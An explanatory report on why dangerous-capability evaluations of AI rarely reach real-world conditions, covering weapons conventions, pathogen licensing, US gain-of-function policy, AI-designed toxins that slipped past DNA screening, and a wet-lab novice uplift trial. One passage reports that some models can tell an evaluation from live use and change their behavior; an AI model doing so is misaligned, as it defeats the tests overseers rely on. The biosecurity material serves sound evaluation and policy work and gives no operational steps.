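# Legal and Practical Limits on Testing AI Systems in Real-World Settings

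## What is real-world testing of an AI system, and what can limit it?

Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means trying the system under the conditions in which people will use or misuse it, with the actual materials, machines and customers. In most testing, a developer instead gives a new model questions and exercises on a computer and infers from the scores how it would perform elsewhere. Where the stakes are low, as with translation or bookkeeping, anyone can easily check that inference by using the model for the task and looking at the result. The gravest dangers are much harder to check. For example, nobody can responsibly give amateurs the ingredients for a deadly virus to find out whether a model helps them make it.

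A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive its overseers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists these subjects in its survey of practice among the Forum's members, which are large developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

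Developers run these evaluations before release because a release can be hard to undo. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it has published. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) was an early call for developers to look for dangerous capabilities during and immediately after training. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has since published a framework that names, in advance, the capabilities it would consider too dangerous to release without safeguards. Evaluations help the company decide whether a model has reached them. According to the Forum, companies run many biology evaluations after training but before adding safeguards, to learn what the model can do if someone gets past them.

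The frameworks' thresholds are difficult to test because they describe events in the world. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out the companies' thresholds for hacking as they stood in January 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's highest level if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Meta's first level is a fully automated break-in at a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice. Evaluators could observe either event directly only by causing it, so they approach it in steps.

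### From a quiz to the real setting

The cheapest step is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically, that gives comparable scores for different models. By the Forum's estimate, an assessment based mostly on benchmarks takes days. It is often enough to clear a model that scores below one already judged safe. But benchmark scores are only loosely linked to harm. Training data may contain the answers, and once the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Even if a model gets a perfect score in virology without having seen the answers in training, the score doesn't show whether someone using the model could keep a cell culture alive.

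A simulated task requires the model to act. In hacking, the common form is "capture the flag", in which a model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a more elaborate closed network of simulated computers, which the model has to find its way through over many stages. Red teaming, a related method, means trying to make a system produce harmful output or behavior in order to find its weaknesses. Human experts usually do it, so they can follow up a surprising answer, which a fixed exercise doesn't allow. For a model close to a threshold, the Forum estimates that testing a single critical skill takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings are worrying.

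The simulation leaves out important parts of a real attack. The exercise gives the model a definite goal, whereas a real intruder would have to work out what was worth stealing, and cyber ranges may have no defenders. A model may also have seen published solutions to the puzzle. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can tell an evaluation from live use and change their behavior accordingly.

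Evaluators measure uplift by testing how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet, which a quiz or simulation cannot show. The usual design is a controlled trial that randomly assigns who gets the model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows why the comparison group is essential. In one early study, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even though no group had worked without a chatbot. When RAND, a research organization, ran a similar exercise with 45 participants and gave some of them only the internet, the teams with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI also found no statistically significant uplift among 100 participants, half of them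 biologists with doctorates. These studies tested models that have long since been superseded, and are of interest now for their design.

Both of the later studies were about information and plans, and OpenAI itself pointed out that such a study does not test whether anyone could physically build what the plans describe. Many trials still take place only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, while 47 people with a technical background and some programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Other trials take place in a wet lab, where people handle biological or chemical material. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices worked in a wet lab for eight weeks.

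A wet-lab trial of this kind replaces the dangerous organism, substance, target or task with a harmless one. It is far closer to the real threat than a quiz, but it may overstate the danger because the organizers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which an attacker would have to obtain. It may also miss a real effect if the sample is small or the chosen task is slightly wrong. Because these trials are expensive, the Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers could run them for every model, and suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk. Outside funding helps, and the Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a large wet-lab study that it is funding jointly with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics.

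The last step is to test the system in the real setting, without proxies. Defenders are alert, materials are scarce or dangerous, and customers act for their own reasons. Evaluators no longer have to argue that the exercise resembles the threat, but this is also the step they most often cannot take. The Forum notes that testing the full extent of a risk often "poses legal and safety challenges", and gives this as the reason even its most realistic assessments rely on proxies.

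### Three tests that someone might want to run

The problem is most severe in wet labs, on live computer networks and in dealings with real customers. An invented example of each follows to illustrate the obstacles.

A health agency might want to know whether a model lets untrained people make a dangerous virus. It could recruit volunteers, give half the model and the other half only the internet, supply everyone with the same equipment, and count how many produce live virus. A complete test would also check whether the virus spreads.

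Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could black out a city. It gives the model an internet connection and the name of a working electricity company, then waits to see whether the company's security staff notice the attack in time to stop it.

Suppose a company with a popular chat assistant wants to know whether its gambling warnings help customers. It turns the warnings off for half of them without telling anyone, and after a year it counts the bankruptcies in each half.

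All three tests would produce better evidence than any quiz. None could go ahead as described, but the obstacles differ.

### Four kinds of limit

One limit is prohibition, which means that the law forbids some acts whatever the tester's purpose. The health agency reaches this limit at the final stage, because no authority can license anyone to release a dangerous virus among the public to see how far it spreads. The electricity company is prohibited from causing the blackout, because it can consent to a test of its own machines but cannot consent for a patient on a ventilator across town. The chat company's current test raises other problems first, but testing a version that manipulated customers into ruinous bets would violate the European Union's AI Act, which bans AI systems that manipulate people into significantly harmful decisions.

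Other acts are lawful only with someone's permission. Governments authorize particular laboratories, and particular people in them, to hold the most dangerous pathogens. Under computer-crime law in the United States and the United Kingdom, whether an intrusion is illegal depends largely on whether it was authorized, so an electricity company can hire specialists to attack its network and report a stranger to the police for doing the same thing. When a test involves customers, the permission needed is usually their own consent. Getting permission is sometimes a formality, but it becomes a serious barrier when the tester needs agreement from too many people to ask them all, as would happen if a test program could copy itself from one company's machines to the next.

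Hazard can limit a test even when the test is legal. Even if the health agency had every license it needed and stopped short of any release, it would still be teaching untrained people to grow something lethal. The more useful the model was, the more of them would succeed, so the most informative result would also be the most dangerous. A clumsy probe of a consenting electricity company could still cut power to a hospital, and customers who lose their houses through bankruptcy during an experiment do not get them back when it ends. Containment can reduce the hazard, but it usually makes the test less realistic. An attack on an isolated copy of the network cannot reach the hospital, so it cannot show whether a real attack would.

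The last limit is scale, which applies when the tester cannot run a test large enough or fast enough to give an answer. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 10% succeed with the model, so that the model doubles their chance of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the agency needs about 430 people in each group, or 860 in total. The wet-lab trial had 153 participants, less than a fifth of that number.

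Testing for rare harms requires far more customers. If each customer has a chance *p* of being harmed, the chance that none of *n* customers is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *n* of roughly 3/*p*. A company that observes no harm would therefore need about 300,000 customers in its test before it could claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 100,000. By the end of a year-long test, it may also have replaced the model. The network test is hard to scale for different reasons. Security staff learn from the first attack, so a second attack doesn't test the same conditions, and a success against one company is weak evidence about the others.

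These limits have different remedies. A license to handle a virus removes the permission limit but not the limit on scale, which it may even make worse, because few laboratories qualify and each has room for only so many people. Extra funding can pay for participants but gives no legal authority. An owner's consent makes an intrusion lawful but not safe. Replacing the virus with a harmless stand-in removes the prohibition and most of the hazard, and often much of the permission problem, but the agency still needs its 860 people and must now argue that success with the stand-in predicts success with the virus. Confusing the limits can lead someone to give up a test that a signed letter would have made possible, because they mistook a missing permission for a prohibition. It can also lead to a lawful study that is too small to answer its question, if they treated a license as the only obstacle.

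### Who runs the test

Permission to test covers particular people and places, so whether a test is lawful can depend on who runs it. Developers do much of the testing themselves, generally through teams separate from those that build the models. They can switch off their own model's safeguards at any time, but an outsider who bypasses them may be violating the terms of use. Contractors work under the developer's authority and bring skills it lacks. For example, three of the four early biology studies that Peppin and colleagues tabulate involved the same firm, Gryphon Scientific. Independent organizations such as METR and Apollo Research design their own tests, but they depend on the developer for access to a model before its release.

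Government bodies can run tests that others cannot, such as those on classified subjects. The Frontier Model Forum says a developer may lack the data or expertise needed to test a model on these subjects, and a private researcher without a security clearance could not lawfully see the test questions, let alone write them. In the United States the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings, and said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, funded research for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), and OpenAI provided the model access.

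Even government testers can need a developer's permission to test its models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the US framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary. A month later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. If those reports are right, the institute faces a permission limit, and the same evaluation could go ahead in Washington but not in London because the companies chose to admit US government testers but not British ones.

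Testers who get permission may also have too little time to use it. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper favors longer testing periods and "structured access", which means controlled use of a model under set conditions. A week is enough for a set of benchmarks, but the wet-lab trial with 153 novices took eight weeks.

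## Why can a test not use a real pathogen or chemical weapon?

A trial with a real pathogen would show whether people who can write a plan can also carry it out. Doing so takes sophisticated equipment, time and practical skill learned only at a laboratory bench, as Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*.

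Work with dangerous pathogens and chemical agents can be legal. Vaccine researchers grow anthrax, and the British defense laboratory at Porton Down makes small amounts of nerve agent to test protective equipment. Whether the work is legal depends first on why someone has the material, and then on who they are and where they keep it.

### The purpose of the work

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which nearly every country has joined, states may never develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, as a vaccine does. The convention does not list forbidden agents or define "protective". A government testing an AI model could reasonably argue that its trial is protective because the result would guide its defenses,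 but that argument would cover only a small quantity, such as a few test tubes of virus. Article I separately bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use, with no exception for peaceful purposes. A trial in which novices built a device for spreading anthrax would therefore be much harder to defend than one in which they only grew the bacteria.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also defines weapons by purpose, but in more detail. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Article II permits peaceful uses such as industry, research and medicine, protective uses "directly related" to defense against toxic chemicals, and certain military and police uses. For the most dangerous chemicals, which include nerve agents and mustard gas, the convention allows only research, medical,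 pharmaceutical and protective purposes, and it limits each country to one tonne in total. International inspectors check compliance. The biological convention has no inspectors, so governments must judge one another's laboratories largely from the outside.

Both conventions bind states and require them to forbid the same conduct to people under their control. In the United States, 18 U.S.C. 175 makes it a crime to develop, produce or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Even without proof of a plan to use the agent, the same section allows up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly possesses a type or quantity not reasonably justified by protective work, genuine research or another peaceful purpose. The organizers of a well-documented trial would have a good defense to both charges, but a volunteer who took a vial home would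 not. Under 18 U.S.C. 175c, anyone who makes or possesses the smallpox virus without the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services faces at least 25 years in prison, even if their purpose is good.

The equivalent statute for chemical weapons is 18 U.S.C. 229, which largely repeats the convention's definition and permitted purposes. Commerce Department regulations are stricter and bar the private firms they cover from producing the most dangerous chemicals for protective purposes. An AI company therefore could not justify making nerve agent by saying it was helping to defend the public, although that is the most natural description of such a test. It would have to show that the work was for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

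British law has a similar structure. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 uses the convention's test of purpose and sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires a license to make or hold the most dangerous chemicals.

### What a licensed laboratory could do

If a government accepts that the health agency's purpose is protective, the agency can grow a known virus only with permission. In the United States, it would need to satisfy the select agent rules, which govern several dozen of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, keep the material secure and accept inspections. Everyone with access must pass an FBI background check.

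The rules for human pathogens, in 42 CFR Part 73, also require each person with access to have suitable education, training or experience for handling the agent. The health agency wants to recruit novices because they lack this background. It could train them first, but the trial would then no longer measure how much a model helps a beginner.

Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval for "restricted experiments". These include making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors rely on to treat it, and inserting genes for the most lethal toxins into another organism. A laboratory's existing registration would therefore not allow it to test whether an AI model helps people make such a pathogen resistant to an antibiotic.

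The laboratory must also suit the organism. US guidance from the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and resembles a school laboratory. Level 2 is for moderate hazards. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, and air flows inward so that it does not carry germs out. Level 4 is for dangerous agents that often have no vaccine or treatment, and staff usually wear sealed suits with their own air supply. Few level 4 laboratories exist, and they could hardly accommodate the 860 beginners from the earlier calculation.

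An institutional biosafety committee reviews much of this work locally. In the United States, its legal authority comes mainly from NIH funding. According to an NIH comparison (2026), the current NIH guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at institutions that NIH supports. A trial that grew an unmodified virus could fall outside them, although the select agent rules would still apply if the virus was on the select agent list. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified agents that cause human disease. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* listed the draft as still under consideration on November 24. An AI company that rented a private laboratory and took no NIH money might fall outside both versions.

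European rules depend less on who funds the work. Directive 2009/41/EC requires a laboratory to get a national authority's consent before it begins higher-risk work with genetically modified micro-organisms. British regulations from 2014, administered by the Health and Safety Executive, impose a similar requirement. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 also requires laboratories to notify the government about listed pathogens and allows the police to ask who has access to them.

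### Making a pathogen more dangerous

The US rules are tighter when a test would change the organism. Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent or toxin so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts, usually to prepare for changes that might occur in nature. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that the order came a day before a 2024 oversight policy was due to take effect, and that it directed officials to revise or replace that policy. NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and announced that it would suspend existing grants, according to its *Implementation Update*.

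The replacement took more than a year. Issued on July 20, 2026, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. The outcomes are:

- making an agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
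- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Growing an existing virus without changing it is not on this list, so the health agency's simplest trial could still receive federal money. A trial of whether a model helps people make a virus more contagious would be ineligible, because a positive result would be one of the seven outcomes. The ban covers research with a substantial risk of producing such an outcome, even if the agency hopes every participant fails, and a more capable model raises that risk. An independent body must first review whether borderline projects fall into the prohibited category.

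This ban is a condition of funding, and breaking it is not in itself a crime. An institution that violates the policy can lose its grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require further legislation, so a company that pays for its own research is outside the ban for now. A university that takes federal money must report such work each year, even when a private sponsor pays for it.

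The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also reports that an interagency group will monitor AI in biology, which is far less restrictive than a ban. US funding policy therefore begins to restrict a test at almost exactly the stage that would be most informative, when researchers would make the agent.

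Some scientists think the categories are too wide. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, argued that shutting down several of them would weaken the country's ability to deal with infectious disease. It is still unclear how wide they will be in practice. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency had already flagged were to stay on hold until it set its own requirements. Federal guidance was due within 120 days of the policy, by November 17. A week after that deadline, Harvard Medical School listed no such guidance from NIH and still described the projects as paused.

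### Why a licensed laboratory would still refuse

A laboratory with a lawful purpose, a registration, vetted volunteers and funding would still be teaching people to make a weapon. At the success rates assumed earlier, a trial of 860 people would produce about 65 amateurs who had each made a dangerous virus and could presumably do so again. An FBI check can reveal a criminal record but cannot predict what someone will do with a new skill ten years later.

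Another reason is the risk of accidents, which happen even to professionals. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease and died. In 2004 researchers became infected with SARS at a national virology institute in Beijing. The outbreak infected nine people and killed one researcher's mother, who had caught it while caring for her daughter. Beginners would presumably do worse. A nerve agent does not spread from person to person in this way, so a chemical accident would probably be smaller, though it could easily kill the participants. Removing the volunteers does not solve the problem. Pannu and colleagues warn of accidents when an AI model is connected to laboratory work that generates large amounts of data from live, infectious pathogens.

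The result would also be hazardous. If the participants succeeded, the laboratory could destroy the live virus, but it would have to guard indefinitely the record of which instructions worked for a beginner. Pannu and colleagues warn that AI-generated biological designs could become a "blueprint" for anyone once public. The record from a successful trial would be more useful than a blueprint because people would have tested the instructions. The organizers could hardly publish enough for other scientists to check their work. The U.S. Government policy covers this kind of harm by including information hazards among the consequences that funders must consider.

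Other governments might also doubt the purpose of such a test. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without any live agent, to learn how well it would spread germs. The Bush administration said the project was defensive and complied with the Biological Weapons Convention. Critics thought building the bomblet broke the treaty whatever the motive, and US officials had disagreed about whether it did. A program that trained hundreds of amateurs to make live virus would look more suspicious to other governments. Opening it to foreign observers might ease the suspicion but would also show them how to make the virus.

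### Two studies that stopped at the computer

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, encountered these problems after a Swiss government laboratory invited them to speak about possible misuse of their technology. Their software proposed new molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how they made it favor toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for predicted toxicity. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules, some with higher predicted toxicity than the known agents. The known nerve agents were not in the model's training data.

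The researchers did not make any of the molecules or use software to check whether and how chemists could make them. They wrote that they had already gone as close as they dared and had crossed "a grey moral boundary". They could delete the molecules from their computers, they added, but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. The study dates from an earlier period of AI and its speed is no longer surprising, but its method of stopping before synthesis has lasted.

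A larger study made the same choice. In October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, including researchers from Microsoft, published *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* in *Science*. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms, often by checking whether they resemble known ones. The team asked whether AI could redesign a harmful protein so that its DNA no longer resembled known sequences but the protein might still work. They used openly available design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 toxins and other proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the screening software that suppliers use.

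The software missed many of them. Its makers then worked with the researchers on corrections, and detection rose to an average of about 97% for the variants most likely to have kept their function. The team kept the weakness confidential during this work. A new US standard was meant to address the same weakness by switching from screening for resemblance to screening for function on October 13, 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the guidance suppliers needed to apply the standard had still not appeared on October 2.

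Nobody made the redesigned proteins. *MIT Technology Review* reported that Microsoft kept the study entirely digital to avoid any perception that it was developing biological weapons, the same concern that the CIA's bomblet had raised. To find out which variants still worked, the team would have had to manufacture toxins and measure the harm they did.

They also restricted the data. *Science* published the study without the most sensitive material, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, controls access to that material. It sorts the files into tiers by hazard, reviews who is asking and why, and requires approved users to accept conditions. Other researchers therefore need its approval to check the work.

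### Would the designs have worked?

The obvious objection to both studies is that their designs are only predicted to be harmful. A toxicity model can be wrong, especially about molecules unlike those it was trained on. A redesigned protein may fold into roughly the right shape and still not function. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) notes that designs must be physically made before they can hurt anyone, and both manufacture and delivery are difficult. If most of the designs would fail at those stages, a count of 40,000 molecules or 70,000 variants greatly overstates the danger.

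Fabio Urbina, the lead author of the 2022 study, accepted part of this. He told *The Verge* that the list might well contain many false positives and that his team did not want to verify it, but he worried that some highly potent molecules would remain. If only one in a hundred of the 40,000 molecules were as toxic as predicted, there would still be 400, though an attacker would have to make and test molecules to find out which. The study is good evidence that designing candidates had become easy, but weak evidence about how hard the remaining steps are.

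The *Science* study partly addressed this problem by using computer predictions of structure to estimate which variants were most likely to have kept their function, and concentrating on whether the screening software caught those. This is a sensible standard for a DNA supplier, because the supplier doesn't know whether an unfamiliar sequence works either and must still decide whether to fill the order. The missed sequences showed a real fault in the software, but the study could not determine how many working toxins could have passed through it.

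Other evidence makes it unsafe to assume that AI designs generally fail. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) refers to an experiment in which scientists used AI models to design entirely new viruses and then made them. The scientists could test whether these viruses worked because they infect bacteria, not people. There is much less evidence about dangerous designs. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, lists examples of worrying biological abilities that AI might provide. When it was written, experiments had fully confirmed only one of these, the design of virus variants that evade immunity. The design of more toxic molecules had been explored only on computers.

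## What can a laboratory trial with harmless stand-ins show?

Researchers can use a harmless virus as a stand-in to study the physical work that neither of those computer studies included. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) describes what an ideal test of this kind might look like. The essay appeared on Planned Obsolescence, a blog that the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra edits.

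In Righetti's test, the organizers recruit non-experts and give each $50,000 and access to a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab. Half have an AI mentor and half can only look things up on the internet. Over about three months, each person tries to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. They have to find and adapt a method, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' customer checks and learn the necessary manual skills. Anyone who succeeds wins a large sum.

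Righetti proposed this because easier tests can reassure people that a model is safe but can't convince them that it is dangerous. If a model fails a biology quiz, its developer can reasonably conclude that it is safe. If it passes, critics can object that real laboratory work is harder, and the developer writes a harder quiz. Models might eventually pass every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. Righetti thought success in a full trial might persuade them, but he left open whether a 5% success rate among participants would be alarming enough or whether it would take 50%.

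He also suggested ways to make the test safer. Participants could make a defective virus that would at worst cause mild, treatable illness, while an expert watched and stepped in if necessary. A trusted team working with law enforcement could handle the most sensitive steps, such as getting past DNA suppliers' screening. But that team would not be novices, so the trial would no longer show whether novices could do those steps.

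### The Active Site trial

Nobody has run the ideal test. The nearest attempt is the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors. The stand-in was adeno-associated virus, which does not cause disease. Doctors use it in gene therapy to carry genes into cells.

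The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not typical members of the public. Active Site paid them by the hour for 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organizers blocked their access to chatbots.

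The five tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assemble pieces of DNA (known as cloning), produce the virus in cells, and measure a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks. Staff told participants the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. Graders did not know which group had produced the samples.

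An independent ethics board approved the trial. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorized publication. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board. The Forum's role was a potential conflict of interest because its members make the models tested in the trial. However, the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began and their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group, so a funder would have had difficulty shaping the main result.

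### What the novices achieved

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

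The researchers also published differences and ratios for each task, which imply these counts:

| Task | AI group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |
| Cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

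The clearest difference was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the other group, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This is suggestive, but the test checked only for an advantage to the AI group, and a two-sided test would give a P value of about 0.05. The researchers also did not correct for testing several tasks.

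Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, AI probably helps novices somewhat, but it could also slightly lower their chance of success.

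The researchers then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. These 21 results overlap, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. Some of the early steps also required little skill. Participants passed one by reporting that they had started the task and another by requesting materials, even the wrong ones. Still, the pattern held across all four tasks, and the researchers put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

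### How many people a clear answer would take

The planners had expected much higher success rates. From pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed by the researchers were less optimistic but still expected 12% and 27%.

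At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, a trial of this size could easily miss a large effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean that AI raised the novices' success rate to about 12%.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level:

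*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. If AI doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, *n* is about 320 per group. At the 156 hours per person that Active Site scheduled, 640 people would spend roughly 100,000 hours in the laboratory, about four times the total scheduled for its trial. If AI instead multiplied the success rate by 1.42, as the combined estimate suggests, the trial would need about 1,500 people per group and nearly half a million hours.

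Money is probably not the main obstacle to a larger trial. METR (2026) put the cost of the original trial at $1.9 million. A trial of 640 people would cost about $8 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of people, and probably less because most of the expenses are fixed. METR describes skilled staff as the scarcer resource, since the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

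Organizers could run a smaller trial by choosing an easier task. Confirming a difference as large as the one in cell culture would take about 200 people per group, because both groups succeeded much more often at that task. But growing cells is further from making a virus, and organizers might learn little about the harder task from a clear result on the easier one.

### What the trial left out

Active Site supplied the materials and the laboratory, and it kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to carry out the whole project. All three choices probably made the success rates higher than an attacker without this help would achieve. Their effect on the measured advantage of AI is less certain.

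The overall advantage from AI is the product of the ratios for each stage, where each ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, counting only people who reached that stage. The trial estimates only the ratio for laboratory work. If that ratio is 1.4 and AI also made people 1.5 times as likely to obtain the right materials, the overall ratio would be 2.1, and the trial would have understated the advantage. If bad advice instead made them only 0.7 times as likely to obtain the materials, the overall ratio would be about 1, and the trial would have overstated it.

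A trial that leaves out buying materials could understate or overstate the effect of AI. A model might help someone find suppliers or write a convincing order, and the trial would then understate the advantage. If suppliers refuse suspicious customers however well they write, fewer people in both groups would reach the laboratory. The ratio between the groups' success rates would stay the same, but AI would produce fewer additional successes than the trial suggests.

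Setting up a laboratory depends heavily on information, such as which machine to buy and why it isn't working. A chatbot could reasonably be expected to help with this, so leaving setup out of the trial may understate the advantage of having one. But the trial's cloning task gives some reason to doubt this. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to request the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

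The organizers separated the tasks mainly for safety, so that participants could not use what they made in one task in the next. For example, staff supplied the DNA for making the virus. In a real project, a mistake in the DNA would ruin the virus weeks later. A model that helped people plan ahead and catch such mistakes would therefore be more useful in a real project than in the trial, but a model that introduced them would also do more damage.

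Participants also could not email anyone or post questions on forums. This made the internet group weaker than a real person without AI, who could ask a knowledgeable friend, so it probably exaggerated the advantage of AI. The ban on studying outside the sessions presumably lowered success in both groups. The public would also have found the same models less helpful, because the public versions have safety filters.

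Results from a harmless virus may not hold for a dangerous one. Researchers use adeno-associated virus routinely, so good instructions are easy to find. A dangerous virus might be harder to grow and have fewer public instructions, which would lower success in both groups. AI might then help more, because it could piece together scattered information, or less, because its training data contained little on the subject. Testing this directly would require people to work with the dangerous virus too, which the stand-in was meant to avoid. Researchers could partly check the stand-in by repeating the trial with several harmless viruses of different difficulty. If AI's advantage stayed about the same across them, it would be more reasonable to assume that it held for a dangerous virus too.

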